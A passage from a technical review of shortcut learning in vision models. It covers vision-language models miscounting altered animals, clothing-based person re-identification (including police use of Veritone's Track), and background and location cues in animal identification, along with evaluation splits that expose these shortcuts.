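A picture of a stove can suggest a pan only if the model connects the stove with kitchens. To measure how much of a scene a model can infer from one object, Vilas and colleagues also asked LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, in the experiment described earlier, which of eight scenes the object came from and whether that scene was indoors or outdoors. The eight scenes were four kinds of room, a coast, a forest, a mountain and a skyline. They asked both questions with and without the rest of the picture, using 2,392 objects from 1,004 photographs.

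When shown the whole photograph, both models named the scene correctly about 97% of the time. When shown only the object, LLaVA was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable, since a lamp could come from a bedroom or a living room. When the researchers accepted any scene where the object appeared in their data, both models scored about 85%. On the indoor-or-outdoor question, LLaVA scored 93.8% and InternVL 85.0%.

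An object was a better clue to its scene if it was common there, rare elsewhere and large in the picture. Vilas and colleagues estimated the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. They measured specificity as the share of pictures containing the object that show that scene. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity roughly doubled the odds of a right answer in both models. Size mattered most for the question of whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

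The models could infer an object's scene even when they misnamed the object. LLaVA got the scene right 41.8% of the time when it misnamed the object and 65.6% of the time when it named it correctly. The figures for InternVL were 31.0% and 60.4%.

Vilas and colleagues followed the image tokens through the layers of the language model to find where this information is located. They first compared the tokens covering an object when it was shown with its scene and without it. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. Both models answered more accurately about objects whose tokens changed less, even after the researchers accounted for object size.

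They then applied the language model's final step, which normally scores possible next words, to the image tokens at every layer. For each picture, they averaged the three highest scores for the correct scene's name among the image tokens. They tested how well this average separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL in the first layer, and rose to about 0.8 in later layers. For "indoor" and "outdoor", LLaVA stayed below 0.5 in most layers, while InternVL started near chance and reached 0.85 around layers 25 to 28.

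The image tokens therefore contain information about the specific scene from the start, while the broader category appears late or is held elsewhere. These findings are correlational, because the researchers did not alter the tokens to see whether the answers changed. They also did not ask about absent objects, so it remains untested whether recognizing a kitchen leads these two models to report a pan that isn't there.

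### Familiar things with a part added or removed

A picture of a five-legged dog clearly contradicts the expectation that dogs have four legs. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues added one leg to pictures of 91 animals and made similar changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. They tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The models counted the legs of the altered animals correctly only 2.1% of the time and gave the usual number in 94% of their answers. People who saw the altered pictures for two seconds were right 93.8% of the time. GPT-5, tested later, got 4.8% of the leg counts right.

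The problem persists in models released in 2026. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, with four answers to choose from. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

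In about 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number, far more often than random miscounting would produce. Models gave the usual number in about two-thirds of cases when a part was missing, but in only 22 to 36% of cases when there was an extra part. Accuracy in this test cannot be compared with the 2025 figures because the pictures and the form of the questions differ. In the main test, the models ran without extended reasoning, and the strongest models of late 2026 were not included. On everyday photographs, by contrast, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* found that all the models it tested recognised objects well.

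### Testing the explanations

Poor visual detail explains some of the missed objects. Wang and colleagues found that most models denied that odd objects were present less often when the picture was cropped closer to them. But poor detail explains little of the miscounting. Tripling the width of the pictures in Vo and colleagues' test raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points when Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which removed information from the picture and made the animal or object harder to recognise.

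Vo and colleagues also looked for the missing information inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier trained on the output of its image encoder told four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time. The full model scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing, because it almost always answered "four". The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected. However, the five-legged pictures had an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have partly learned to detect traces of it.

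Text is a plausible source of these expectations. Vilas and colleagues gave the language models underlying LLaVA and InternVL an object's name without a picture, and the models chose a plausible scene 79% and 94% of the time, respectively. The wording of the question seems to matter less. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal", accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the knowledge comes from the visual side of the model, but the test shows only that the picture is enough for the model to use that knowledge. A model that recognises a parrot could still be drawing on what it learned about parrots from text.

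The role of co-occurrence in training data is harder to test, and none of these studies varied the data. The effect of specificity fits this explanation, but a direct test would train otherwise identical models on different pairings of objects and scenes, much as Xiao and colleagues did with classifiers and backgrounds. Models can also make the error without familiar pairings, when the expectation comes from the rest of the picture. Vo and colleagues drew grids in a pattern they had invented, with one cell that broke it. Models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.4% of the time, and 43.5% of their answers matched the number that fit the pattern.

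### Whether prompts and training help

Instructions help a little. Telling models to answer only from what is visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points in Vo and colleagues' test, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, a warning that some images had been altered added 4.3 points, and extended reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models they tried it on. But step-by-step prompting slightly lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the questions about objects in unusual scenes.

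A stronger hint can have a larger effect. GPT-4.1 counted 9.5% of the altered animals' legs correctly without help and 60.8% after two labelled examples and a statement that the animal had an unusual number of legs. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8.3%. The hint rules out the usual number, so some of GPT-4.1's improvement may come from better guessing.

Training a model to locate what it counts seems more effective. Moondream-2B, a small model that marks the position of each item, counted 74.4% of the altered animals' legs correctly. Molmo-72B, which marks positions in only some of its answers, scored 48.9% overall and 90.1% when it marked them.

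Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions about unexpected and expected objects, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format. Accuracy on their benchmark rose from 79.6% to 82.9%. The model correctly rejected 89.8% of absent objects, up from 84.7%, but the share of present objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

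## Matching people by their clothes, and what a swap does

Clothes play roughly the same role in person re-identification as backgrounds do in object recognition. They usually indicate the right answer, and they fill more of the picture than the features that would still identify the person next week. *COCAS* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2020) opens with a bank robbery in December 2015, after which the suspect ran behind a laundromat, changed clothes and fled. A system that had been tracking her by her coat would have lost her when she changed.

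### Why training favours clothes

Researchers were matching people by clothing before they adopted neural networks for the task. *Evolution of ReID* (Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes early systems that represented a pedestrian as a histogram of colours, a set of textures and edges, or a list of attributes such as clothing type. Deep networks learn their own features during training, but the pictures and the usual training sets encourage them to rely on clothing too.

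Surveillance cameras record people from a distance, so the face occupies few pixels. Yu and colleagues' network receives each person as an image of 256 by 128 pixels. In an example from *SapiensID* (Kim, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a standard Vision Transformer cuts the picture into 576 patches, and the face covers 25 of them. Some pictures show no usable face. In *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a face detector found a face in only 80% of computer-generated pictures of pedestrians.

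In the standard training sets, including Market-1501, CUHK03 and DukeMTMC-reID, each person also keeps the same outfit. A coat identifies its wearer in every training picture, just as the desk identified the mug. Clothing is both highly predictive and highly available, in Hermann and colleagues' terms, so training does little to make a network learn the shape of a nose.

Wan and colleagues measured how much the training set matters. Their pictures came from a video game, so they could choose what each character wore. A model trained on characters who never changed clothes ranked the right character first in 93.9% of searches when the test kept those clothes, but in only 63.1% when the test included other outfits. A model trained on all the outfits scored 92.9% and 90.8% on the same two tests, though its training pictures also came from twice as many cameras.

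A further experiment makes it unlikely that the extra pictures explain the gain. Wan and colleagues trained four networks on pictures from two cameras, then added a third camera to the training set. When the characters wore a new outfit in the added pictures, rank-1 accuracy at matching people across a change of clothes rose in three networks and stayed the same in the fourth. When the added pictures repeated an outfit already in the training set, this accuracy fell in three of the four. In PCB, a well-known re-identification network, it fell from 62.0% to 57.5%.

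Kim and colleagues found the same preference in their model, SapiensID, which they trained on a mixture of datasets. The model could learn a different weight for each part of the body in each dataset. It learned to give more weight to clothing in datasets recorded over a short time, and to the upper torso in datasets that span a longer time, in which people change clothes.

### A commercial system that uses clothing

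Police in the United States already use Veritone's Track to follow people by their build and clothing. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), users can search footage by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. Track then assembles a timeline of the person's movements across cameras and locations. The footage can come from police body cameras, drones, mobile phones, home security cameras or YouTube. In May 2025, Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors had been using it in criminal investigations since August 2024.

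Queen Mary University of London reports that Veritone acquired some of the technology in 2022 from Vision Semantics, a company founded by Sean Gong, one of the university's professors. Veritone advertises "confidence-based similarity detection" among "human-like objects", which suggests the same basic design as the matchers described earlier. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, told StateScoop (2024) that Track relies on attributes such as height and distinguishing clothing or marks. A company spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm also uses skin tone to tell people apart, but that users cannot search by it. The Marshall Project (2025) mentioned the restriction on users but not the algorithm's use of skin tone.

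Track's cues were chosen partly for legal reasons. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the tool was meant to help find suspects where the law does not allow police to track faces. At least a dozen states limit face recognition, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025). Such laws often refer to biometric data, which generally means fixed characteristics such as faces, gait and fingerprints. Clothes are not fixed, but body size is harder to classify.

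Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the distinction means little in practice. Somebody who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day, so he considers tracking by these attributes "pretty equivalent to face recognition". His argument is persuasive about privacy, but the comparison holds for accuracy only if the combination of items is unusual, because a common coat and backpack will also match other people.

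Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a product brief, describes Track as a tool for analysing recorded video that supports human decisions and "does not perform automated identification or enforcement". An investigator who watches the clips can reject a false match but may never see the clip of a missed one, so missed matches are harder to correct. MIT Technology Review gave no error rates for Track, and they can't be inferred from other systems' scores.

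*Surprise, Surprise* (Chemello, 2026) reports that the camera company Flock offers police a search tool similar to Track, called FreeForm, which finds people as well as vehicles by their visual characteristics.

### What happens when one person wears another's clothes

A simplified matcher shows how the errors arise. Suppose it scores the similarity of two images as

$$s = 0.7\,c + 0.3\,b$$

where $c$ is how well the clothes agree and $b$ is how well the bodies agree, each on a scale from 0 to 1. (Real matchers mix the two together in one embedding, so nobody can read the weights off like this.) The gallery holds one record of person A and one of person B, each in their own clothes. A camera then films A wearing B's clothes.

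| Compared with | Clothing agreement | Body agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's record | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| A's own record | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.37 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the matcher accepts B's record and rejects A's, so it makes both a false match and a missed match from a single image. As in the mug example, no threshold can fix both errors.

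Changing the weights can. If clothing has weight $w$ and the body has weight $1-w$, the two similarities become

$$s_B = w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.8w, \qquad s_A = 0.1w + (1-w) = 1 - 0.9w$$

B's record ranks first when $0.2 + 0.8w > 1 - 0.9w$, which means $w$ is greater than 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. So a matcher can fail this test without relying mainly on clothes. With equal weights, B ranks first by 0.60 to 0.55, because the outfits differ more than the bodies do. If A and B had similar builds, with a body agreement of 0.6 instead of 0.2, B would rank first at any clothing weight above about 0.31.

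### New clothes, matching clothes and swapped clothes

A swap is only one of the ways in which clothes can mislead a matcher. A person may put on something new, or two people may dress alike. The same formula, with a clothing agreement of 0.1 between any two different outfits, gives different errors in each case:

| What the camera sees | Similarity to A's record | Similarity to B's record | Error at a threshold of 0.6 |
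|---|---|---|---|
| A in the usual clothes | 1.00 | 0.13 | None |
| A in new clothes | 0.37 | 0.13 | Missed match |
| A in the usual clothes, which B's record also shows | 1.00 | 0.76 | False match |
| A in B's clothes | 0.37 | 0.76 | Both |

With two people in the gallery, only the swap ranks the wrong person first. In a large gallery, new clothes can do this too, because they may resemble what someone else was wearing. A new-clothes test on thousands of images therefore contains some accidental near-swaps, and their number depends on how people dressed. Patterns printed on clothing have also misled such systems.

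Clothes-changing re-identification is the research field's name for matching people who wear different clothes in the query and the gallery. Its early datasets all contain the new-clothes test:

- **VC-Clothes**, by Wan and colleagues, has 19,060 images of 512 characters from the game Grand Theft Auto V, each in one to three outfits.
- **COCAS**, by Yu and colleagues, has 62,382 images of 5,266 real people in two or three outfits each. Thirty cameras recorded them in commodity markets on four days.
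- **PRCC** has 33,698 images of 221 people. Wan and colleagues criticise it for using only an indoor laboratory with simple backgrounds.
- **LTCC** also records people in different outfits, although Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, point out that some of them have only one.

Some of these datasets include people who happen to wear similar clothes. Wan and colleagues list this as one of the difficulties of VC-Clothes, but they don't report a separate score for it. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues describe a deliberate swap, and the PRCC and LTCC protocols that Nir and colleagues follow require only a change of outfit. Scores on these datasets therefore probably understate the effect of a true swap, since most new outfits don't match the clothes of a particular other person.

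A swap test would not be hard to build, because the game behind VC-Clothes lets researchers dress any character as they wish. Wan and colleagues also mention DG-Net, an image generator that can swap the clothing colours of two real pedestrians, but not the clothes themselves.

### The first measurements

In VC-Clothes, each character wears one outfit in front of cameras 2 and 3 and may wear another in front of cameras 1 and 4. Wan and colleagues compared searches between cameras 2 and 3 with searches between cameras 3 and 4, where the clothes changed. PCB's rank-1 accuracy fell from 94.7% with the same clothes to 62.0% with different ones. A method built on hand-designed colour and texture features dropped from 90.5% to 35.7%. A network that models the parts of the body separately had the smallest drop, from 93.9% to 69.4%.

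The two camera pairs also show different scenes, so clothes may not account for the whole drop. A second comparison reduces this problem. The researchers trained the networks on cameras 3 and 4 only. They also drew the gallery from those cameras and took the queries from camera 1 or 2. PCB ranked the right character first in 72.3% of searches when the query showed an outfit that was also in the gallery, and in 53.9% when it did not. This 18-point gap is a better estimate of the effect of clothing than the original 33 points, although the scenes at cameras 1 and 2 still differ. It may somewhat understate the effect of a complete change of clothes, because only part of the gallery matched the familiar outfit.

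Wan and colleagues checked the result from game characters on Real28, a small set of real images showing 28 volunteers on three days. They trained a model that combines body and face features on Market-1501, a dataset in which nobody changes clothes. The model ranked the right volunteer first in 48.1% of searches when matches in the same clothes counted, and in 8.2% when only matches in different clothes counted. With so few volunteers the exact figures are unreliable, but accuracy fell when clothes changed, as it did in the game.

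COCAS instead tests whether a search can succeed when the user knows what the person is wearing now. Each query pairs a photograph of the person in one outfit with a picture of another outfit, and the gallery shows the person in the second outfit. Yu and colleagues have in mind a lost child whose family could supply a recent photograph and a picture of the clothes the child had on that day.

Yu and colleagues' network has one branch for the body, face and hair and another for the clothes. It reached 46.8% mAP with both branches, 28.7% with the body features set to zero, and only 12.2% with the clothing features set to zero. The clothes were the stronger cue, but clothing features alone ranked the right person first in just 27.6% of searches. In the examples shown, a picture of red clothes brings up people in red, whoever they are. The body features distinguish between people dressed alike.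 When the researchers trained the network on identities alone, without the pictures of clothes, its mAP was only about 9%.

Those scores without clothing were low partly because Yu and colleagues blurred the faces and backgrounds in most of their experiments to protect privacy. On the unblurred images, the full network's mAP rose from 46.8% to 52.8%. However, the way they built the dataset may have raised the scores. They found the same person in different outfits by searching for similar faces and then checking the results by hand, so people whose faces were never clear are probably under-represented.

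### Recent scores on PRCC and LTCC

PRCC is no longer a useful test when each person's clothes stay the same, because Nir and colleagues list seven methods, including their own, that rank the right person first in 100% of searches. A model can get a perfect or nearly perfect score while relying heavily on clothing. Kim and colleagues tested SOLDIER, a network trained partly on Market-1501, and found that it ranked the right person first in 99.5% of PRCC searches with the same clothes and in 26.9% with changed clothes.

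The next table gives mAP, which leaves more room for scores to differ. LTCC's general test does not require a change of clothes. The SapiensID figures come from Kim and colleagues, and the others come from Nir and colleagues. Nir and colleagues trained two versions of their method, MINER, and the table uses the one that scored higher when people had changed clothes.

| Method | PRCC, same clothes | PRCC, changed clothes | LTCC, general | LTCC, changed clothes |
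|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL (2022) | 99.8% | 55.8% | 40.8% | 18.0% |
| DIFFER (2025) | 98.6% | 64.7% | 52.8% | 31.6% |
| SapiensID (2025) | 98.8% | 72.6% | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| MINER (2026) | 99.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% | 34.4% |

All four lose 26 to 44 points on PRCC when the clothes change. They lose 17 to 33 points on LTCC, but their scores there start much lower. The general LTCC test is already hard, so clothing cannot be the only obstacle there.

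The ranking of the methods also depends on the dataset. When people change clothes, SapiensID beats DIFFER by almost 8 points on PRCC but trails it by almost 14 on LTCC. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues think this is because the two methods rely on different cues to identity, so they combined them in the candidate-reordering experiment described earlier.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports that reading for SapiensID. The model collects features around points on the body, from the nose down to the ankles. The researchers set all of these features to zero and then restored them one part at a time. With only the nose, eyes, mouth and ears restored, mAP on PRCC with changed clothes was 70.5%, compared with 72.6% for the whole body. On LTCC, the scores were 14.1% and 17.8%. The head alone therefore gave about 97% of the whole-body score on PRCC but only 79% on LTCC, where faces are probably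 smaller or more often turned away.

This evidence is not conclusive. Information spreads between the patches of a Vision Transformer, so a feature collected near the nose may also contain information about the coat.

The model still probably prefers faces because of how it was trained. About nine-tenths of its training images came from the web, and Kim and colleagues sorted them into individuals by facial similarity. They acknowledge that such a collection contains few pictures in which the face is hidden. A network trained on it could rely on faces and rarely be wrong, much as one trained on Market-1501 can rely on coats. On LTCC, the face then fails as a cue because the camera often does not capture it well enough, even though the face itself has not changed.

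The comparison is complicated because SapiensID is one model used for all tests, while Nir and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, trained a new model for each dataset. That could put SapiensID at a disadvantage on LTCC, but its training data included the training images from both LTCC and PRCC, so unfamiliarity with LTCC doesn't fully explain its score of 17.8%.

Methods have improved since 2022, but unevenly. Among those that Nir and colleagues compare, rank-1 accuracy with changed clothes rose from 55.2% for CAL to 74.5% for the best method on PRCC. On LTCC it rose from 40.1% to 60.9%, so even the best method still ranks the wrong person first in about four searches in ten. On VC-Clothes, where the cameras and lighting are simulated, the best method now reaches 89.1%.

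All of these are closed-set scores, so they do not show how often a system with a threshold would accept a stranger in a similar coat. An open-set test could measure that if some of the strangers were dressed like people in the gallery.

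## When place, camera or recording conditions stand in for the individual

A lynx keeps to a territory, so the same few camera traps photograph it year after year. If no other lynx passes a particular trap, a system can identify the animal by recognising the trap. The same risk exists in any dataset where each individual has its own place, recording device or day. This includes first-person video, where the task may be to identify the person wearing the camera. *Automatic acoustic identification of individuals in multiple species* (Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two birds, only one of which lives near a river. A classifier could tell their recordings apart by the sound of the water. In data like these, the background can reveal the exact individual, whereas it usually only hints at an object's category.

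### People and the scenes behind them

Tian, Yi and colleagues (*Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification*, 2018) used a second network to mark which pixels in each picture belonged to the person, so they could replace the background with a plain average colour or one of 100 photographs from the internet. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for an existing matcher, DGD, and for the researchers' own matcher.

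| Background in the test pictures | CUHK03, DGD | CUHK03, new matcher | Market-1501, DGD | Market-1501, new matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2% | 92.5% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| Plain colour | 77.2% | 91.7% | 71.1% | 80.5% |
| Random photograph | 64.0% | 91.1% | 58.4% | 79.8% |

DGD's score on CUHK03 fell 10 points when the background was removed and another 13 when it was replaced with an unrelated scene. The paper's text puts the total drop at 28.4 points, but the scores in its table give 23.2. Removing the background takes away a helpful cue. A random background can also mislead the model, because a stranger's image may have the same scene as the query while the right person's image has a different one. Both drops may be partly due to cut-out edges, which were absent from DGD's training images.

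Tian and colleagues also kept the scenes but filled in the people with the average colour. A network trained on ordinary pictures still ranked the right person first in 5.3% of CUHK03 searches, well above chance. A network trained on the blanked-out pictures reached 37.1%. The backgrounds therefore held much more information about identity than the first network had used, although the blank patch also showed the person's outline. They attribute this to the datasets, each of which comes from a few neighbouring cameras.

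Their remedy replaces the background of a training picture half of the time. If $M$ is 1 for pixels on the person and 0 elsewhere, and $R$ is a random surveillance scene, the picture $I$ becomes

$$I' = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot R$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. This alone raised a basic network's rank-1 accuracy on the ordinary Market-1501 pictures from 75.6% to 79.5%. The new matcher in the table also analyses the head, upper body and lower body separately, so its stability may not come from the random backgrounds alone.

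### Animals photographed on another day or at another place

Rodriguez, Noshahri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, trained networks to recognise ten laboratory rats from photographs taken in test chambers. They compared how well the networks did on new photographs from the training sessions and on photographs from a different session. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training data | Test on the same sessions | Test on a different session |
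|---|---|---|
| One session | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| Several sessions | 92.8% | 43.7% |

When the model was trained on one session, photographs from another session had an average similarity of 0.13 to the right rat and 0.58 to the closest wrong one. Training on several sessions narrowed this gap but did not close it. The experiment covers only one group of rats, and it doesn't separate changes in the recording from changes in the animals.

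In a second experiment, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the effect of recording conditions separately. They divided recordings of flies, mice and zebrafish into two parts and made one part 5% brighter, slightly blurred and lower in contrast. They then checked whether idtracker.ai, a tracking program with a reported accuracy of nearly 99.9% within single recordings, gave each animal the same name in both parts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, average agreement fell from 0.98 without a mismatch to 0.52 with the strongest mismatch. Retraining the program on the second part raised agreement only to 0.61. The retrained program could tell the animals apart within the second part almost as well as before (0.95), but it had often carried over the wrong names.

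The clearest figures on changes of place come from lynx. Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024), in *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, trained networks on pre-2020 photographs of 103 lynx and tested them on later photographs. In the table, a "new location" for a lynx is one where no training photograph showed that lynx.

| What the network received | All test photographs | New locations |
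|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| Background only | 27.1% | 3.5% |
| Lynx only | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Lynx only, with the camera's location written on the image | 52.1% | 11.0% |

The last row is the most informative because the researchers added the cue themselves. Writing the location on the picture improved results overall but worsened them whenever a lynx had moved. However, removing the background recovered only 2.4 of the 36 points that separate the two columns for whole images. Most of that gap must have other causes, perhaps including a shortage of training photographs of the lynx that turn up in new places.

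### Measuring what the background gives away

Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026) extended the background test to 34 animal datasets in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*. They ran each search with the whole image, with the animal alone, and with the animal's markings removed. For species that people identify by their markings, the third score is the higher of the results from the scene with the animal blanked out and from the animal's bare outline. The table shows rank-1 accuracy for DINOv3, a general-purpose image network not specially trained on these animals.

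| Animals | Chance | Whole image | Animal only | Markings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 3.0% | 82.1% | 81.6% | 3.2% |
| Lynx | 1.9% | 68.1% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| Saimaa ringed seals | 0.7% | 46.6% | 24.4% | 39.1% |

To compare datasets, the researchers subtract chance from both scores and divide:

$$\text{recoverable share} = \frac{R_{\text{removed}} - R_{\text{chance}}}{R_{\text{whole}} - R_{\text{chance}}}$$

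For the lynx this is 54.7/66.2, or 83%. For the seals it is 84%, and for the zebras less than 1%.

A high share shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that the model depends on it. On a set of cow photographs, the animal-identification network MegaDescriptor scored 100% with whole images, 70.9% without the markings and 99.0% with the cow alone, so it could identify the cows almost as well without the background. The seal results are more worrying, because DINOv3 scored higher without the seals' markings than with the animal alone.

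Blanking out an animal in a photograph leaves a hole the shape of the animal. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to fill the hole with plausible scenery. They divided each model's mAP on the empty scenes by its mAP on the jaguars alone. Across 16 models that had not been trained on these jaguars, the ratio ranged from 0.52 to 1.17, and three models scored higher on the scenery than on the jaguars. A version of MiewID, a network trained on many animal species, had the lowest ratio, which suggests that training on animal markings reduces reliance on the background. However, even the best model reached an mAP of only 30% on the original photographs.

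Models can also be trained on cut-out animals. When Upadhyay and colleagues trained MegaDescriptor with cut-outs three-quarters of the time, the number of datasets with weak recognition of the animal and a strong shortcut fell from seven to three. Some datasets left this group only because the shortcut weakened, while recognition of the animal remained poor.

### Birds and the sounds around them

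Fieldworkers who record birdsong usually keep only the stretches in which the bird sings. Stowell and colleagues also kept the stretches without song. If a classifier trained on songs can identify an individual bird from a stretch in which the bird is silent, it must be using the background sound.

Researchers tested a classifier on recordings of chiffchaffs, tree pipits and little owls. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct match scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. On silent stretches, the classifier scored close to 70% for chiffchaffs, whose training and test recordings were a day apart. For pipits, whose recordings were weeks apart, it scored at chance. The time gap probably matters, though the habitats differed too.

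In another test, the researchers added background sound from a different bird's territory to each song. This made little difference in most cases but strongly reduced performance for chiffchaffs recorded within a single year.

Stowell and colleagues also used the same mixing in training, combining every song with background sound from each of the other birds so that no background belonged to one bird alone. This, together with sound features learned from the recordings, removed the chiffchaffs' drop in the mixing test. Across the species, it also made the classifier's scores two to six times less sensitive to added backgrounds. Extra data does not explain the benefit, because a half-mixed training set of the original size reached the same AUC as the full one, 92.6%. However, the scores on silent stretches hardly changed, so the classifier was still picking up some information from the surroundings.

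Mixing did not solve the hardest case, which was recognising chiffchaffs across years. AUC was above 85% on recordings from the same year as the training data but only around 60% on recordings from a later year. Part of that difference comes from training on 5,107 recordings in the first case and 324 in the second. With just 15 recordings per bird, the same-year score was 70 to 80%, so the fairer estimate of the drop is 10 to 20 points. Chiffchaffs can also replace nearly all the syllables in their song between years, so the cue that identifies a bird may change along with the background.

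### How neighbouring frames inflate a score

A system can also succeed by recognising the moment of recording. Suppose a camera trap takes three nearly identical frames each time an animal visits, and a researcher assigns each frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test frame lacks a near-copy in the training set only if the other two frames from that visit also went to the test set. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of the test frames have a near-copy in the training set.

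Now suppose the system correctly names 98% of frames that have a near-copy and 40% of frames from visits it has never seen. Its score will be

$$0.96 \times 98\% + 0.04 \times 40\% = 95.7\%$$

If the researcher had kept each visit's frames together, the score would have been 40%, which is a much better guide to how the system will do next month. In general, with $n$ frames per visit and a share $q$ of frames in the test set,

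$$A_{\text{random}} = (1 - q^{\,n-1})\,a_{\text{copy}} + q^{\,n-1}\,a_{\text{new}}$$

where $a_{\text{copy}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies with and without a near-copy. Longer bursts make the problem worse. With ten frames per visit, only about one test frame in two million would lack a near-copy.

*CzechLynx* (Picek, Belotti and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 39,760 lynx photographs, includes at most three frames per visit, partly because neighbouring frames are so alike. Thinning the frames is not enough unless the remaining frames from each visit also stay on the same side of the train/test split. The same problem arises for matchers when the gallery contains the frame taken a second after the query.

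### Splitting by visit, date, place and camera

The usual first step is to keep each recording entirely on one side of the split between training and test data. *CHIRP dataset* (2026) divides its one-second clips of birds by source video, and *ApexID* (2026) divides its animal photographs by observation. For the many older collections without dates, *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024) groups pictures with similar embeddings and splits the data by group. Grouping by visit does not separate places, though. After Fergus grouped camera-trap pictures in a similar way for species recognition, 16 to 18% of the validation and test pictures still had the same camera view as a training picture.

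Splitting by date separates the training and test sets further. Where dates exist, *WildlifeReID-10k* trains on roughly the oldest 85% of each animal's observations and tests on the rest. *SeaTurtleID2022* (2024) reports that random splits overestimate performance compared with splits by date. Pathak and Rawat note in *Coarse Attribute Prediction with Task Agnostic Distillation* that background and timestamps also make it easier to match people over short periods. But a split by date doesn't remove background cues when animals stay in the same territory. The lynx test described above was split by date, and 27.1% of the animals could still be identified from the background alone.

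Splitting the data by place addresses this. The lynx dataset, *CzechLynx Dataset (v1.0)*, includes a split that puts separate populations into training and testing, so a matcher is tested on both new animals and new scenery. Even then, a query and its correct match may come from the same camera trap within the test region.

The rule described earlier for person re-identification closes that gap by excluding matches from the same camera. Pictures of everyone else from the query's camera stay in the gallery, so relying on the background lowers the score instead of raising it. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a stranger filmed by the query's camera ranks above the right person filmed by another camera. However, the rule also removes any individual seen by only one camera from the test, which could exclude many territorial animals.

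A background-only test is still useful even after these steps. Stowell and colleagues recommend it as a routine check and ask researchers to publish background recordings alongside the trimmed songs so that others can run the test.

### Using location openly

Location is also real evidence about which animal a photograph shows. Picek, Neumann and Matas therefore remove it from the image and add it back as a separate term. For each lynx $k$,

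$$\text{score}_k = \Phi_k(\text{animal}) \times \Psi_k(\text{place})$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the network's estimate from the animal alone and $\Psi_k$ gets smaller with distance from where that lynx was last seen. If the coat slightly favours lynx A over lynx B, by 0.45 to 0.40, but the place favours B by 0.6 to 0.2, the products are 0.09 and 0.24 and the answer is B.

Accuracy from the animal alone was 52.5% overall and 19.1% at new locations when the network was trained with a method that lets it be less certain about rarely photographed lynx. Adding the last known location raised these to 60.9% and 19.6%, so nearly all the benefit came from lynx in familiar places. When the researchers used each animal's most frequent location instead, accuracy at new locations fell to 17.7%.

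*Spotted* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hyenas and leopards. Two photographs taken a short time apart at distant camera traps are unlikely to show the same animal, because it would have had to travel implausibly fast. The system combines such constraints with visual similarity to propose matches, which a person then checks.

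## Methods that reduce reliance on clothing

The lynx researchers could cut an animal out of its background and score the place separately. Clothes are harder to remove because they cover most of the body. In *MSP-REID*, He and Wan (2026) point out that erasing a person's clothes from a picture also erases much of their outline, proportions and posture. Removing the colour doesn't work well either. When Pathak and Rawat added greyscale pictures to a network's training in *Colors See Colors Ignore*, its rank-1 accuracy on LTCC with changed clothes fell from 44.9% to 38.3%, probably because the network had first learned from colour photographs. Most researchers therefore instead train the network to keep less information about the outfit in its embedding.

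### Penalising features that reveal the outfit

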